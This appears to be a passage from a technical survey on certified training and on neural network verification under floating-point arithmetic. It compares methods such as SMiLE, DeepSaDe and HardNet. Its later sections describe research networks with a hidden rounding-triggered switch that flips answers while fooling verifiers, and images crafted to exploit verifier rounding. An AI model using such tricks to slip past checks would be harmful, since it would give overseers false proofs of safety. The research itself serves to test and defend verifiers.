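Kong and colleagues study systems that move partly at random, such as an aircraft in turbulence. A controller should bring the system to a goal region before it enters an unsafe one. To prove that this is likely, they train a network called a certificate, which assigns a number V(x) to every state x. It has to satisfy four conditions:

- V(x) is at least 0 everywhere in the domain.
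- V(x) is at most 1 in every starting state.
- V(x) is at least β in every unsafe state.
- Outside the goal and unsafe regions, V(x) falls on average as the system moves.

A quantity that is never negative and falls on average has at most a 1/β chance of rising from 1 to β. The system therefore reaches the goal safely with a probability of at least 1 − 1/β. For this bound to be 95%, β must be 20.

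Each condition adds a penalty for every cell where it applies. For an unsafe cell, the penalty is max(0, β − the lower bound on V in the cell). If β is 20 and interval bound propagation (IBP) bounds V between 18 and 25, the penalty is 2, even if the true minimum is 21. The fourth condition depends on the derivatives of V, so Kong and colleagues write the average rate of change as a second network with the same weights and pass intervals through it.

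The constant function used earlier to illustrate loose intervals, f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(1 − x), shows why the cells matter. If the rule is f(x) ≥ 0.5 for x between 0 and 1, the loss is 0.5 with a single cell, even though the rule holds. Splitting this range into two equal cells reduces the loss to zero, which proves the rule.

The rule f(x) ≥ 1 is also true, but no finite number of cells brings its loss to zero. A second theorem by Kong and colleagues therefore requires the network to satisfy every condition strictly, in which case its loss reaches zero once the cells are small enough. The theorem does not guarantee that training will find such a network.

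A zero total is much stronger evidence than the low average losses of certified training on images. Those averages cover only the cubes around training examples, and they can be low even when a few bounds are bad. Here the cells cover the whole domain, and no penalty is negative, so the total is zero only if every penalty is zero. With the equal weights of 1 that Kong and colleagues used, even a total of 0.001 means that no condition is violated by more than 0.001 anywhere.

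The method is a counterexample to the claim that no training loss can prove a constraint. But its proof comes from evaluating a sound bound over the whole domain with the final weights, which is what a verifier does. The method repeats this check during training and stops once the check succeeds, but there is no guarantee in advance that it will.

### How often training reached zero

Kong and colleagues tested the method on two tasks, training a certificate for a fixed controller and training a controller and certificate together. They required a probability of at least 95% in every case. One of their test systems was geometric Brownian motion, a random process whose noise grows with the size of the state.

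| System | State variables | Trained networks | Cells | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | Certificate | 9,227 | 7 minutes |
| Geometric Brownian motion | 2 | Certificate | 607 | 14 seconds |
| Geometric Brownian motion | 3 | Certificate | 7,319 | 11 minutes |
| Geometric Brownian motion | 4 | Certificate | 61,228 | 71 minutes |
| Geometric Brownian motion | 5 | Certificate | 342,208 | 31.7 hours |
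| Inverted pendulum | 2 | Both | 3,944 | 5 minutes |
| Geometric Brownian motion | 2 | Both | 1,681 | 6 minutes |
| Lorenz system (chaotic) | 3 | Both | 68,502 | 3.9 hours |
| XV-15 tilt-rotor aircraft | 3 | Both | 167,411 | 22.8 hours |

The loss reached zero for all nine, but this result allows for repeated attempts. When the loss for a condition stalled above zero, Kong and colleagues increased the number of cells and restarted training. They also chose by experiment when to split and merge cells. If the algorithm reaches its computing limit, it returns "UNSAT", which here means only that training did not finish, so a valid certificate may still exist.

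Using the bounds during training made the proof much easier. An earlier method by Neustroev and colleagues trains the certificate first and divides the domain afterwards. For the two-variable Brownian motion, it needed 92,911 cells, compared with 607 when the bounds were used during training, and it ran out of memory with three variables. But it was faster on the inverted pendulum, taking about 2 minutes instead of 7.

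The number of cells still limits the method to networks with few input variables. Going from four variables to five multiplied the training time by 27. If adding a sixth did the same, training would take about five weeks. The drone controller described earlier has six inputs, and an MNIST image has 784.

For larger systems, Kong and colleagues offer a weaker guarantee. They first train the certificate as usual, then choose its last-layer weights so that the conditions hold at 100,000 or a million randomly sampled states. Before this last step, every certificate broke a condition at one or more samples. Afterwards, with confidence 1 − 10⁻⁹, the conditions fail on at most a small share of the sampling distribution. For ten variables and a million samples, the bound on that share was 0.013%, and the computation took about a minute and a half.

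That share is less reassuring than it looks because, in ten dimensions, a cube that spans 40% of the range of every variable fills only about 0.01% of the volume. The conditions could fail throughout such a cube, and the probability of reaching the goal safely is proved only if they fail nowhere.

### A complex network between two simple bounds

SMiLE, a method by Francobaldi and colleagues, changes the network so that a solver can ignore most of it, rather than dividing the domain. A complex network turns the input into a short list of numbers, and two much simpler networks compute a lower and an upper bound for each number. The model clips each number to its bounds and passes the list to a linear output layer. All the parts are trainable.

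Suppose the list has a single number z and the output is 2z + 1. For one input, the simple networks give bounds of 0.1 and 0.3. If the complex network returns 0.5, the model clips it to 0.3 and outputs 1.6. Whatever the complex network computes, the output for this input lies between 1.2 and 1.6. This proves, without analysing the complex network, that the input satisfies a rule requiring the output to stay below 2.

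The solver searches for an input and a list of numbers within that input's bounds that together break the rule. If it shows that no such pair exists, the rule holds over the whole domain. If it finds one, training removes that counterexample, even though it may not be real, since the complex network might never produce those numbers.

Francobaldi and Lombardi (2024) introduced this design in *SMLE* for rules about one input at a time. To test whether clean data is enough, they also trained an ordinary network on labels corrected so that all of them satisfied the rule. In the worst cases, the network broke the rule on more than half of the test examples. They proved that every clipped network they reported satisfied its rule, although they left rounding errors to later work.

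SMiLE extends the design to rules that compare two inputs. Its training has three stages:

1. Pretraining fits every part of the model to the data and penalises lower bounds that rise above upper bounds.
2. In the main stage, the solver looks for a pair of inputs that breaks the rule. Gradient descent reduces the data loss and a penalty for this pair, and the weight of the penalty rises while the violation remains.
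3. Post-training ignores the data. It alternates between finding a counterexample and removing it with small changes to the bounds and the output layer. It stops with a proof when the solver shows that no counterexample exists.

The last stage resembles the cycle of verification and repair described earlier, and it may also run out of steps. If it does, SMiLE returns the network with an upper limit on its largest violation, which is a weaker but still useful guarantee. For a monotonicity rule, a limit of 0.02 would mean the output can never fall by more than 0.02 when it should rise.

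If the printed algorithm runs out of steps, it changes the weights once more after computing the limit, so the limit applies to the previous weights. Developers would have to run the solver again to get a limit for the network they receive. This flaw did not affect the experiments, because all 39 networks that Francobaldi and colleagues trained reached a violation of zero.

### SMiLE and CROWN-IBP on MNIST

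One of these experiments compared SMiLE with CROWN-IBP, a certified training method that combines the CROWN and IBP relaxations. The task was to decide whether an MNIST image shows a zero, and the sign of the network's score gave the answer. SMiLE's rule was that if no pixel changes by more than δ, the score must not change by more than ε.

Because the rule holds for every possible image, checking a new image takes only one comparison. If its score is above ε or below −ε, no permitted change can reverse the answer. If the score is between −ε and ε, the system issues a warning.

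In the table, "Clean" is the accuracy on unmodified images, "PGD" is the accuracy under a 100-step attack, and "Verified" is the certified accuracy. The SMiLE figures are averages over ε values of 0.75, 1 and 1.25.

| Largest pixel change δ | Clean, CROWN-IBP | Clean, SMiLE | PGD, CROWN-IBP | PGD, SMiLE | Verified, CROWN-IBP | Verified, SMiLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.010 | 100.00% | 98.80% | 99.90% | 98.47% | 99.90% | 97.57% |
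| 0.025 | 99.80% | 98.60% | 99.70% | 97.90% | 99.60% | 96.37% |
| 0.050 | 99.70% | 97.87% | 99.40% | 96.07% | 99.20% | 94.33% |
| 0.075 | 99.60% | 97.07% | 99.20% | 94.20% | 99.20% | 92.37% |
| 0.100 | 99.60% | 95.87% | 99.30% | 92.17% | 99.00% | 90.57% |

CROWN-IBP was more accurate on all three measures at every δ. An ordinary network classified 99.60% of the clean images correctly, but its accuracy under attack fell from 99.50% at the smallest δ to 66.80% at the largest, and none of its classifications could be verified.

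SMiLE's verified share at the largest δ is also less impressive than it seems. About a tenth of MNIST images show a zero, so a network that always answers "not a zero" would be correct on roughly 90% of images and provably robust to any change in the input.

Training took 7,717 seconds on average with SMiLE and 14,138 with CROWN-IBP. SMiLE classified and checked the 1,000 test images in 0.03 seconds, while CROWN-IBP took 11.20 seconds because it computes new bounds for every image. CROWN-IBP's proofs cover only the cubes around the images it checks, whereas SMiLE's rule covers every pair of possible images that differ by at most δ per pixel.

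### How much the complex network contributes

Francobaldi and colleagues acknowledge that ignoring the complex network may enforce the rule more strictly than necessary. Their formulation implies that this effect is severe for rules about two inputs, because the solver chooses the clipped numbers for each input separately, even when the two inputs are identical. It can therefore pair the highest output that the bounds allow for an image with the lowest output they allow for the same image, and the network passes only if these two outputs differ by at most ε.

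In the MNIST experiment, the two bounding networks and the output layer are linear. The lower bound followed by the output layer is therefore a linear classifier, and its score is within ε of the full model's score. A verified answer has a score more than ε from zero, so the linear classifier must give the same answer. The convolutional network can therefore change only the answers that come with a warning. This probably explains much of the accuracy gap with CROWN-IBP.

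For monotonicity, the solver requires the two outputs to be equal to within its numerical tolerance. The complex network then has no influence, so the finished model is only as flexible as its bounds, which in this experiment had one hidden layer of 32 ReLU nodes. Rules about a single input do not have this problem, because the bounds can be as wide as the permitted outputs allow.

The monotonicity experiment used nine functions of the form y = x + α·sin(ωx), with α from 2 to 4 and ω from 0.4 to 0.8. The slope is 1 + αω·cos(ωx), which becomes negative somewhere if αω is above 1. Eight of the nine functions meet this condition, so the networks trained on them had to depart from the data to be monotonic. Training ended with a proof of monotonicity for all nine functions. The fit was worse for functions that violated monotonicity more strongly, as it would be for any monotonic model.

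The fairness experiment used three datasets for predicting repeat offending, law school admission and local crime rates. The rule was that changing only a person's recorded race (or, for crime rates, the equivalent feature) must not change the output by more than ε. The comparison method, CertiFair, adds a penalty based on a fairness verifier but gives no guarantee for individual inputs. SMiLE was more accurate on all three datasets, and its outputs generally changed less when race changed. All 15 SMiLE networks had a proof that they followed the rule over the whole input domain.

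How much that proof guarantees depends on ε. For law school admission, ε ranged from 1 to 5, measured on the score that the network converts into a probability. A change of 5 can raise the predicted probability from about 8% to 92%. Even a change of 1 can raise it from 38% to 62% and reverse the decision.

### Solving for the last layer

Goyal, Dumancic and Blockeel (2023), in *DeepSaDe*, use a solver to choose weights rather than to find counterexamples. Gradient descent trains all the layers except the last. IBP then computes the range of each input to the last layer, and the solver searches for last-layer weights that satisfy the rule for every combination of values in those ranges. Among those weights, it gives priority to ones that fit the current training examples well.

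One of their rules limits a household's predicted spending on going out to 5% of its income. The last layer needs the income as an input, so an extra connection carries it there unchanged. Suppose the layer computes w₁z + w₂s + b, where s is the income, between 0 and 1, and z is the value of another node, between 0 and 2. The values w₁ = 0.01, w₂ = 0.05 and b = −0.02 satisfy the rule, because 0.01z is at most 0.02 and so the output is at most 0.05s. If gradient descent raised w₁ to 0.03, the output at z = 2 and s = 0 would be 0.04, above the limit of 0. The solver would reject this weight even if no real household produces that combination of z and s.

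In each training step, the method first tries several points along the gradient descent direction, because checking a few candidates is faster than searching. If none satisfies the rule, the solver searches a small box around the previous weights. If that also fails, the method randomly reverses the signs of some gradient components in the next step and tries again.

Updating the earlier layers changes the ranges and invalidates the proof. Goyal and colleagues therefore save a copy of the network before each of these updates and return the saved copy that does best on validation data.

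The DeepSaDe paper compared its method with ordinary training and with penalties, including Semantic Loss, which appeared in the digit experiments. For three tasks, it also used a verifier to look for violations near each data point, where every input, on a scale from 0 to 1, could change by up to 0.1.

| Task | Training | Rule holds on data | Violation found nearby | Accuracy or error | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
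| Household spending | DeepSaDe | 100% | 0% | Error 38.36 | 28 hours |
| Household spending | Penalty | 93.50% | 97% | Error 30.50 | 4 minutes |
| Loans | DeepSaDe | 100% | 0% | 80.04% | 7 minutes |
| Loans | Semantic Loss | 100% | 0.2% | 80.17% | 45 seconds |
| Music genres | DeepSaDe | 100% | 0% | 80.11% | 1.8 hours |
| Music genres | Semantic Loss | 99.97% | 42% | 82.53% | 2 minutes |
| Four MNIST digits | DeepSaDe | 100% | not tested | 6.62% | 63 hours |
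| Four MNIST digits | No penalty | 88.00% | not tested | 23.94% | 54 minutes |
| Sushi preferences | DeepSaDe | 100% | not tested | 11.08% | 4.9 hours |
| Sushi preferences | Semantic Loss | 100% | not tested | 4.06% | 5 minutes |

In the music task, a song by the Beatles had to be classified as rock or pop. The network trained with the Semantic Loss penalty obeyed this rule on 99.97% of the data, but for 42% of the points, the verifier found violations nearby. The spending task was especially hard for a penalty because about 85% of the recorded households broke the rules.

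For the last two tasks, accuracy is the share of examples with every part of the answer correct. DeepSaDe lost most of its accuracy on the digits, where the predicted labels had to add up to more than 10. On the sushi task it was more accurate than Semantic Loss, because the Semantic Loss penalty needed a weight so large that it overwhelmed the data loss.

The proof covers only inputs within the ranges that Goyal and colleagues took from the data. For example, it doesn't apply to a household whose income is higher than any in the data.

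### Correcting every output

Min and Azizan (2024), in *HardNet*, make every network satisfy the rule by adding a final layer that corrects its output. The rule must consist of linear limits on the outputs, written as

b_low(x) ≤ A(x)·y ≤ b_high(x),

where y is the output and the limits may depend on the input x. If f(x) is the uncorrected output, HardNet returns

f(x) + A⁺ · [ReLU(b_low − A·f(x)) − ReLU(A·f(x) − b_high)].

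The two ReLU terms measure how far the output falls below or rises above each limit. A⁺, the pseudoinverse of A, converts these amounts into the necessary change in the output. Multiplying the corrected output by A gives exactly the limit for each quantity that violated one, and the original value for every other quantity. This calculation is the whole proof, and it applies to any weights, including those of an untrained network.

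In an example by Min and Azizan, the first output must be at least x times the second. At x = 1, a network returns 3 and 5. The layer changes these to 4 and 4, which satisfies the rule.

Training passes gradients through this layer, so the network learns with the correction in place. Min and Azizan also prove that if ordinary networks can approximate a function that satisfies the rule, networks with the layer can too.

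In HardNet's simplest experiment, a function had to avoid certain regions for inputs between −2 and 2, but the training data lay only between −1.2 and 1.2. The largest violation was 3.16 for an ordinary network and 3.70 for one trained with a penalty. The penalty increased the violation because it acted only at the training inputs. HardNet had no violations, and its mean squared error was 0.16, compared with 1.85 for the ordinary network, because the constraint supplied information about the range without training data.

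In another experiment, a controller steered a simulated vehicle around two obstacles. The rule limited the steering commands at every position to keep the vehicle in a safe region. DC3 is an earlier method that corrects outputs with gradient steps. The quadratic program is a standard way to adjust a controller's commands without training.

| Method | Cost of the route | Largest violation | Computing time at test |
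|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic program | 948 | 0 | 579 ms |
| Ordinary training | 422 | 157.62 | 0.23 ms |
| Penalty | 480 | 6.92 | 0.22 ms |
| DC3 | 480 | 6.86 | 15.71 ms |
| HardNet | 519 | 0 | 2.71 ms |

HardNet's route cost about 8% more than the penalty's, but it was the cheapest of those without violations.

Many other layers enforce constraints in this way. A sigmoid keeps an output between 0 and 1, and a softmax makes probabilities add up to 1. RAYEN supports several types of convex set, but the set has to be the same for every input. KKT-hPINN allows the constraints to depend on the input, but enforces only equations. DC3 accepts more general constraints, but its guarantee holds only for linear ones, and only in the limit of many correction steps.

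HardNet cannot enforce many of the rules discussed so far. It corrects one output at a time, so it cannot enforce monotonicity or robustness, which compare the outputs for different inputs. It also requires every limit to hold at once, so it cannot enforce the aircraft rule, which is satisfied when at least one other advisory scores lower than "clear of conflict". Developers could instead require one particular advisory to score lower, but this is stricter than the original rule.

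### What each guarantee costs

No experiment has compared all four methods on the same task, so the table shows only each method's results in its own tests. "Cell bounds" is Kong and colleagues' method with a full proof.

| | Cell bounds | SMiLE | DeepSaDe | HardNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constraints accepted | Inequalities on a smooth network and its derivatives | Limits on the difference between outputs for two inputs; the earlier version covers single-input rules | Single-input rules that the solver can handle | Linear limits on the outputs, which may depend on the input |
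| Source of the proof | Zero penalty in every cell | No counterexample within the simple bounds | Last-layer weights chosen by a solver | Algebra of the final layer |
| Accuracy lost | Not measured; every test reached the required 95% | 0.8 to 3.7 points on MNIST | From almost nothing to 17 points | Route cost 8% higher than with a penalty |
| Training time | 14 seconds to 32 hours | About 2 hours on MNIST | 7 minutes to 63 hours | 6 seconds to 6 hours |
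| Largest network tested | Two hidden layers of 64 nodes | Six convolutional layers, about 19,000 parameters | Hidden layers of 50, 50 and 14 nodes | Hidden layers of 200 nodes |
| Can end without a guarantee | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, if its assumptions hold |

All of these networks are far smaller than CNN7, the network used in CTBench, which has more than 10 million parameters. SMiLE and HardNet could use a much larger network, because neither proof requires analysing the network's inner layers. Under a two-input rule, however, a larger network would add little to SMiLE, for the reason given above.

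The first three methods can all finish without a guarantee. Cell bounds may still be above zero when training reaches its computing limit. SMiLE may return an upper bound on the violation that is above zero, and Francobaldi and Lombardi's earlier version just reports failure. DeepSaDe needs the solver to find acceptable last-layer weights at the start, which it may fail to do if the rule is difficult. Once DeepSaDe has saved one valid network, later failures affect only training time and accuracy, because the saved network's proof still holds.

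HardNet cannot fail during training, but its formula requires that the limits never contradict each other and that the rows of A(x) are linearly independent for every input. Suppose the first output must be at least as large as the second and also at least x times the second. These limits coincide at x = 1, so the pseudoinverse in the formula doesn't exist there. Developers have to rule out such inputs across the whole domain before relying on the guarantee.

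## Verified networks that fail when they are run

*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) describes an MNIST network built to expose a gap in verification. The network classified 98.11% of test images correctly when run with 64-bit numbers, but only 0.11% with 32-bit numbers. None of the eight verifiers tested could reliably detect such a change in behaviour.

Most of the proofs described so far, including those obtained during training, apply to a network that calculates with real numbers. A computer rounds after almost every operation, so the network it runs is a slightly different function. For example, HardNet's correction moves an output exactly onto its limit, but rounding can leave it slightly past that limit.

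### How rounding can flip a decision

Computers usually store a network's values as floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. The 32-bit format keeps 24 binary digits. It can represent every whole number up to 16,777,216, but just above that it can represent only every second one.

Suppose a node adds the numbers 1, 16,777,216 and −16,777,216, and the rule is that its output must be at least 0.5. The exact sum is 1, so the rule holds for real numbers. In 32-bit arithmetic, the result depends on the order:

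- If the computer adds the two large numbers first, they cancel. Adding 1 then gives 1, which satisfies the rule.
- If it starts with 1 + 16,777,216, the exact result of 16,777,217 has no 32-bit representation, and the computer rounds it to 16,777,216. Subtracting 16,777,216 then gives 0, which breaks the rule.

With 64-bit numbers, both orders give 1.

Rounding can also break a rule without such large numbers. SoftSign, a function that some networks use in place of ReLU, returns x/(|x| + 1), which never decreases as x rises. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, show that the 32-bit version can decrease. It returns 0.9375 for x = 15, but about 0.93749994 for x = 15.00000286, because the computer rounds the denominator up from 16.00000286 to about 16.0000038. The decrease is only 0.00000006, but it means that a proof of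 monotonicity over the real numbers would not hold for the program.

### Images that a verifier wrongly certified

In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) made the first systematic attempt to turn floating-point errors into violations of a verified rule. They trained robust networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. For each dataset, they chose 32 test images for which MIPVerify, a complete verifier, had proved the robustness rule.

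The researchers dimmed each image until the verifier only just accepted it. They then found the permitted change that brought the network closest to a wrong answer, and made tiny random adjustments until the running network gave one. They repeated this for five ways of computing the same convolutional layers in PyTorch, a popular software library.

The search succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases, 16 on MNIST and 66 on CIFAR-10. The fastest of the five methods, which also makes larger rounding errors, failed on 7 of the 32 MNIST images and 25 of the 32 CIFAR-10 images. In each of these cases, the verifier had reported that no violation existed.

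These failures required images at the edge of what the verifier would accept. CROWN, whose looser bounds leave some room for error, proved the rule for 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but for none of the dimmed ones. However, Jia and Rinard also fooled CROWN by choosing the network's weights themselves.

Jia and Rinard warn that developers cannot guarantee robustness by verifying a network for a change of 0.1 and claiming robustness only up to 0.09999, because the weights affect how large the rounding errors become. Among other remedies, they suggest restricting the network to coarsely spaced values, so that rounding each layer's result to the nearest permitted value removes any error.

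### Networks with a hidden switch

An attacker who supplies the weights can also make a network fail on images that are not borderline. Szász and colleagues took an MNIST network trained to resist changes of up to 0.1 and added a node whose inputs are constants, like the three numbers in the example above. The node's output depends on the number format or the order of addition used by the computer that runs the network, not on the image. Further nodes use this output to switch the network's answers from right to wrong.

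The researchers made some network versions that respond to the number format and three that respond to the order of addition. They ran the order-sensitive networks in eight environments, which combined two software libraries, two types of processor and two batch sizes. They then tested eight verifiers, in ten configurations, on the networks using the first 100 MNIST test images. A configuration passed only if it certified none of the images.

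| What triggers the switch | Environments in which it changed the answers | Verifier configurations that failed |
|---|---|---|
| Number format | Those using the targeted format | 10 of 10 |
| Order of addition, easy to detect | 5 of 8 | 0 of 10 |
| Order of addition, harder | 1 of 8 | 6 of 10 |
| Order of addition, hardest | 0 of 8 | 10 of 10 |

With the easiest switch, the network's accuracy in PyTorch on a graphics processor (GPU) rose from 0.11% to 98.11% when it classified ten images at once instead of one. Every verifier detected this switch.

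The six failures on the harder version came from MIPVerify, MN-BaB, GCP-CROWN and three configurations of β-CROWN. DeepPoly, DeepZ and two verifiers based on them passed. Szász and colleagues attribute this to luck, because their theory does not guarantee that these methods cover every order.

The hardest version defeated every configuration but changed no answers in the eight environments. Szász and colleagues still count it as a failure, because developers can seldom list every order that a complex system might use. That standard is reasonable for a guarantee, but this result is weaker evidence of danger than the other two failures.

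Several of these verifiers already allow for rounding in their own calculations, but their bounds can still fail on a computer that adds the same numbers in a different order. Suppose a verifier bounds the sum of 1, 1 and 16,777,216, added in that order. Every step is exact in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, so it correctly computes both bounds as 16,777,218. A computer that starts with the large number rounds away each 1 and gets 16,777,216, which is outside those bounds.

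Szász and colleagues prove that interval bounds hold for the running network if the verifier uses the same number format, rounding rules and order of addition as the network. Matching these is practical for a small controller on a fixed chip, but much harder for a network on GPUs, where the order of addition can vary from one run to the next.

### How much rounding matters in ordinary networks

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, provides the best evidence on networks that nobody has tampered with. He studied a certifier that computes a number L, which limits how quickly the winning class can lose its lead as the image changes. It certifies an image if

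lead over every other class > L × ε.

Here ε is the straight-line distance between two images, not the largest change to a single pixel. If the lead is 3, L is 8 and ε is 0.3, the lead can shrink by at most 8 × 0.3 = 2.4, so the answer cannot change.

For every certified test image, Murray searched for another image within ε that the 32-bit network classified differently. He found none for three ordinary networks, trained on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. He then altered the weights to add a very large constant in one layer and cancel it in the next. This barely affected accuracy, and the certifier still certified most of the MNIST images. But he now found false certificates for 24 MNIST images, 204 Fashion-MNIST images and 370 CIFAR-10 images (7.9% of those certified).

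The search, like any attack, could have missed violations in the ordinary networks, so Murray also built a certifier that adds an allowance for rounding to the right-hand side of the inequality. In the example above, an allowance of 0.1 would raise the required lead from 2.4 to 2.5, and the image would still pass. The next table shows the share of test images certified for 32-bit networks. In the last column, the certifier also uses measurements from a 64-bit run to reduce the allowance.

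| Test set | Ignoring rounding | Allowing for rounding | With measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |

With the measurements, all but nine of the 9,574 certificates on MNIST can still be confirmed. On CIFAR-10, more than a quarter cannot be confirmed because the allowance is too large, though they may still be true.

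The number format has a much larger effect. Allowing for rounding removed no certificates with 64-bit numbers, but with 16-bit numbers, which many AI chips use for speed, the method certified no images. A developer who verifies a network and then converts it to a shorter format therefore cannot rely on the earlier proof.

### JET and the cost of careful rounding

Verifiers also make rounding errors in their own calculations. Tsao and Talbot's *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, presented at a workshop in July 2026, describes a solver called JET that is meant to avoid this. JET passes intervals through the network, rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. If the result is undecided, it runs the network on the midpoint of the input region, then splits the region in half and repeats.

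They compared JET with four verifiers on nine problems from SAT-ReLU, a benchmark with known answers. Each network has one hidden layer, and each verifier had five minutes per problem. They switched off the attacks that some verifiers run first, so that the results would depend only on the proof methods.

| Verifier | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, ordinary processor | 0 | 2 | 7 |
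| α,β-CROWN, GPU | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| NeuralSAT | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| PyRAT, ordinary processor with careful rounding | 1 | 0 | 8 |
| PyRAT, GPU without careful rounding | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Marabou | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| JET | 2 | 0 | 7 |

All five wrong answers were false proofs, in which the verifier reported that no counterexample existed when one did. They came from two of the nine problems.

Tsao and Talbot attribute the errors to rounding, but the experiment does not rule out other causes. Neither NeuralSAT nor Marabou guarantees careful rounding, yet both gave no wrong answers and solved more problems than JET. In the 2025 verification competition, α,β-CROWN solved the whole benchmark correctly with its attacks switched on and different solver settings, so the errors may matter less in normal use.

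JET's two correct answers were both counterexamples, so it proved no rules in this test. PyRAT with careful rounding proved one and timed out on the rest. Tsao and Talbot attribute the timeouts to the time PyRAT spends switching between rounding modes. JET's difficulties may have more to do with its loose intervals and how it breaks a network into many small constraints. Allowing for rounding does not have to be slow, since Murray's certifier takes only a few milliseconds per image, but that certifier handles a narrower kind of rule.

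JET's intervals are also designed to contain the exact real-number result. They would remove rounding errors from the verifier, but they might not contain the output of a deployed network that adds its numbers in a different order.

Ordinary programming mistakes in a verifier can also produce false proofs. *SoundnessBench* (2024) tests verifiers for false proofs using 26 networks that contain 206 planted counterexamples, chosen to be hard for attacks to find. It revealed bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT. Developers can therefore get a false proof even when nobody is trying to deceive them, so an important proof is worth checking with a second, independently written verifier.

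Another approach is to verify the program that runs the network, including its number formats and order of operations. Manino and colleagues tested eight general software verifiers on 912 pieces of neural network code written in C. On average, the verifiers gave the correct answer for 11% of them and the wrong answer for 3%. They could not reliably check more than one layer at a time, so they are not yet a practical substitute.

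### Input changes outside the certificate

Even a proof that accounts for every rounding error covers only the input changes it specifies. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that this is why certified robustness does not yet make a model secure.

A robustness certificate usually covers changes to an image up to a certain size, measured in one particular way. Suppose it covers every change of up to 0.1 per pixel to an MNIST image, which has 784 pixels. It then covers an attack that changes every pixel by 0.1, which moves the image a straight-line distance of 0.1 × √784 = 2.8, but not an attack that changes a single pixel by 0.2, which moves the image only 0.2. A certificate for a straight-line distance of 0.3 covers a change of 0.3 to one pixel, but only about 0.011 per pixel if every pixel changes equally.

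Both kinds of certificate usually exclude rotations and shifts of an image. Moving a handwritten digit sideways by one pixel can turn pixels at the edge of a stroke from black to white, although a person would barely notice. An attacker can do this without access to the weights or knowledge of the computer's arithmetic, so this gap is probably more serious than rounding for a camera-based system.

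Cullen and colleagues also note that a verifier can certify an image that an attacker has already altered. Suppose an attacker changes an image of a seven by up to 0.5 per pixel until the network reads it as a one, and the network also reads every image within 0.1 of the altered one as a one. The certificate is then valid even though the network's answer is wrong. They add that publishing certificates can help attackers, who learn which small changes are not worth trying, and they recommend showing certificates only to trusted users.

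The example works only because the attacker changed the image by more than the certified limit. Cullen and colleagues accept that the guarantee holds within that limit, but they object that real attackers have no reason to stay within it.

A proof of a narrow claim still rules out every attack of the stated kind, including those nobody has invented yet, which no amount of attack testing can do. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that even partial protection improves security, but fear that users who see the word "guarantee" will neglect other defences. That criticism concerns how people present certificates, not whether the certificates are true. A proof that is false because of rounding or a bug, however, fails to establish even the narrow claim.

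The limit on input changes is less of a problem for global constraints such as the aircraft rules, because engineers choose the region to cover the situations they care about. However, these rules depend on the program around the network. Engineers state a rule in feet and radians, but the verifier checks a network whose inputs other code has already rescaled. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) calls this the "embedding gap". If the rescaling is wrong, the proof is correct for the network but covers the wrong encounters.
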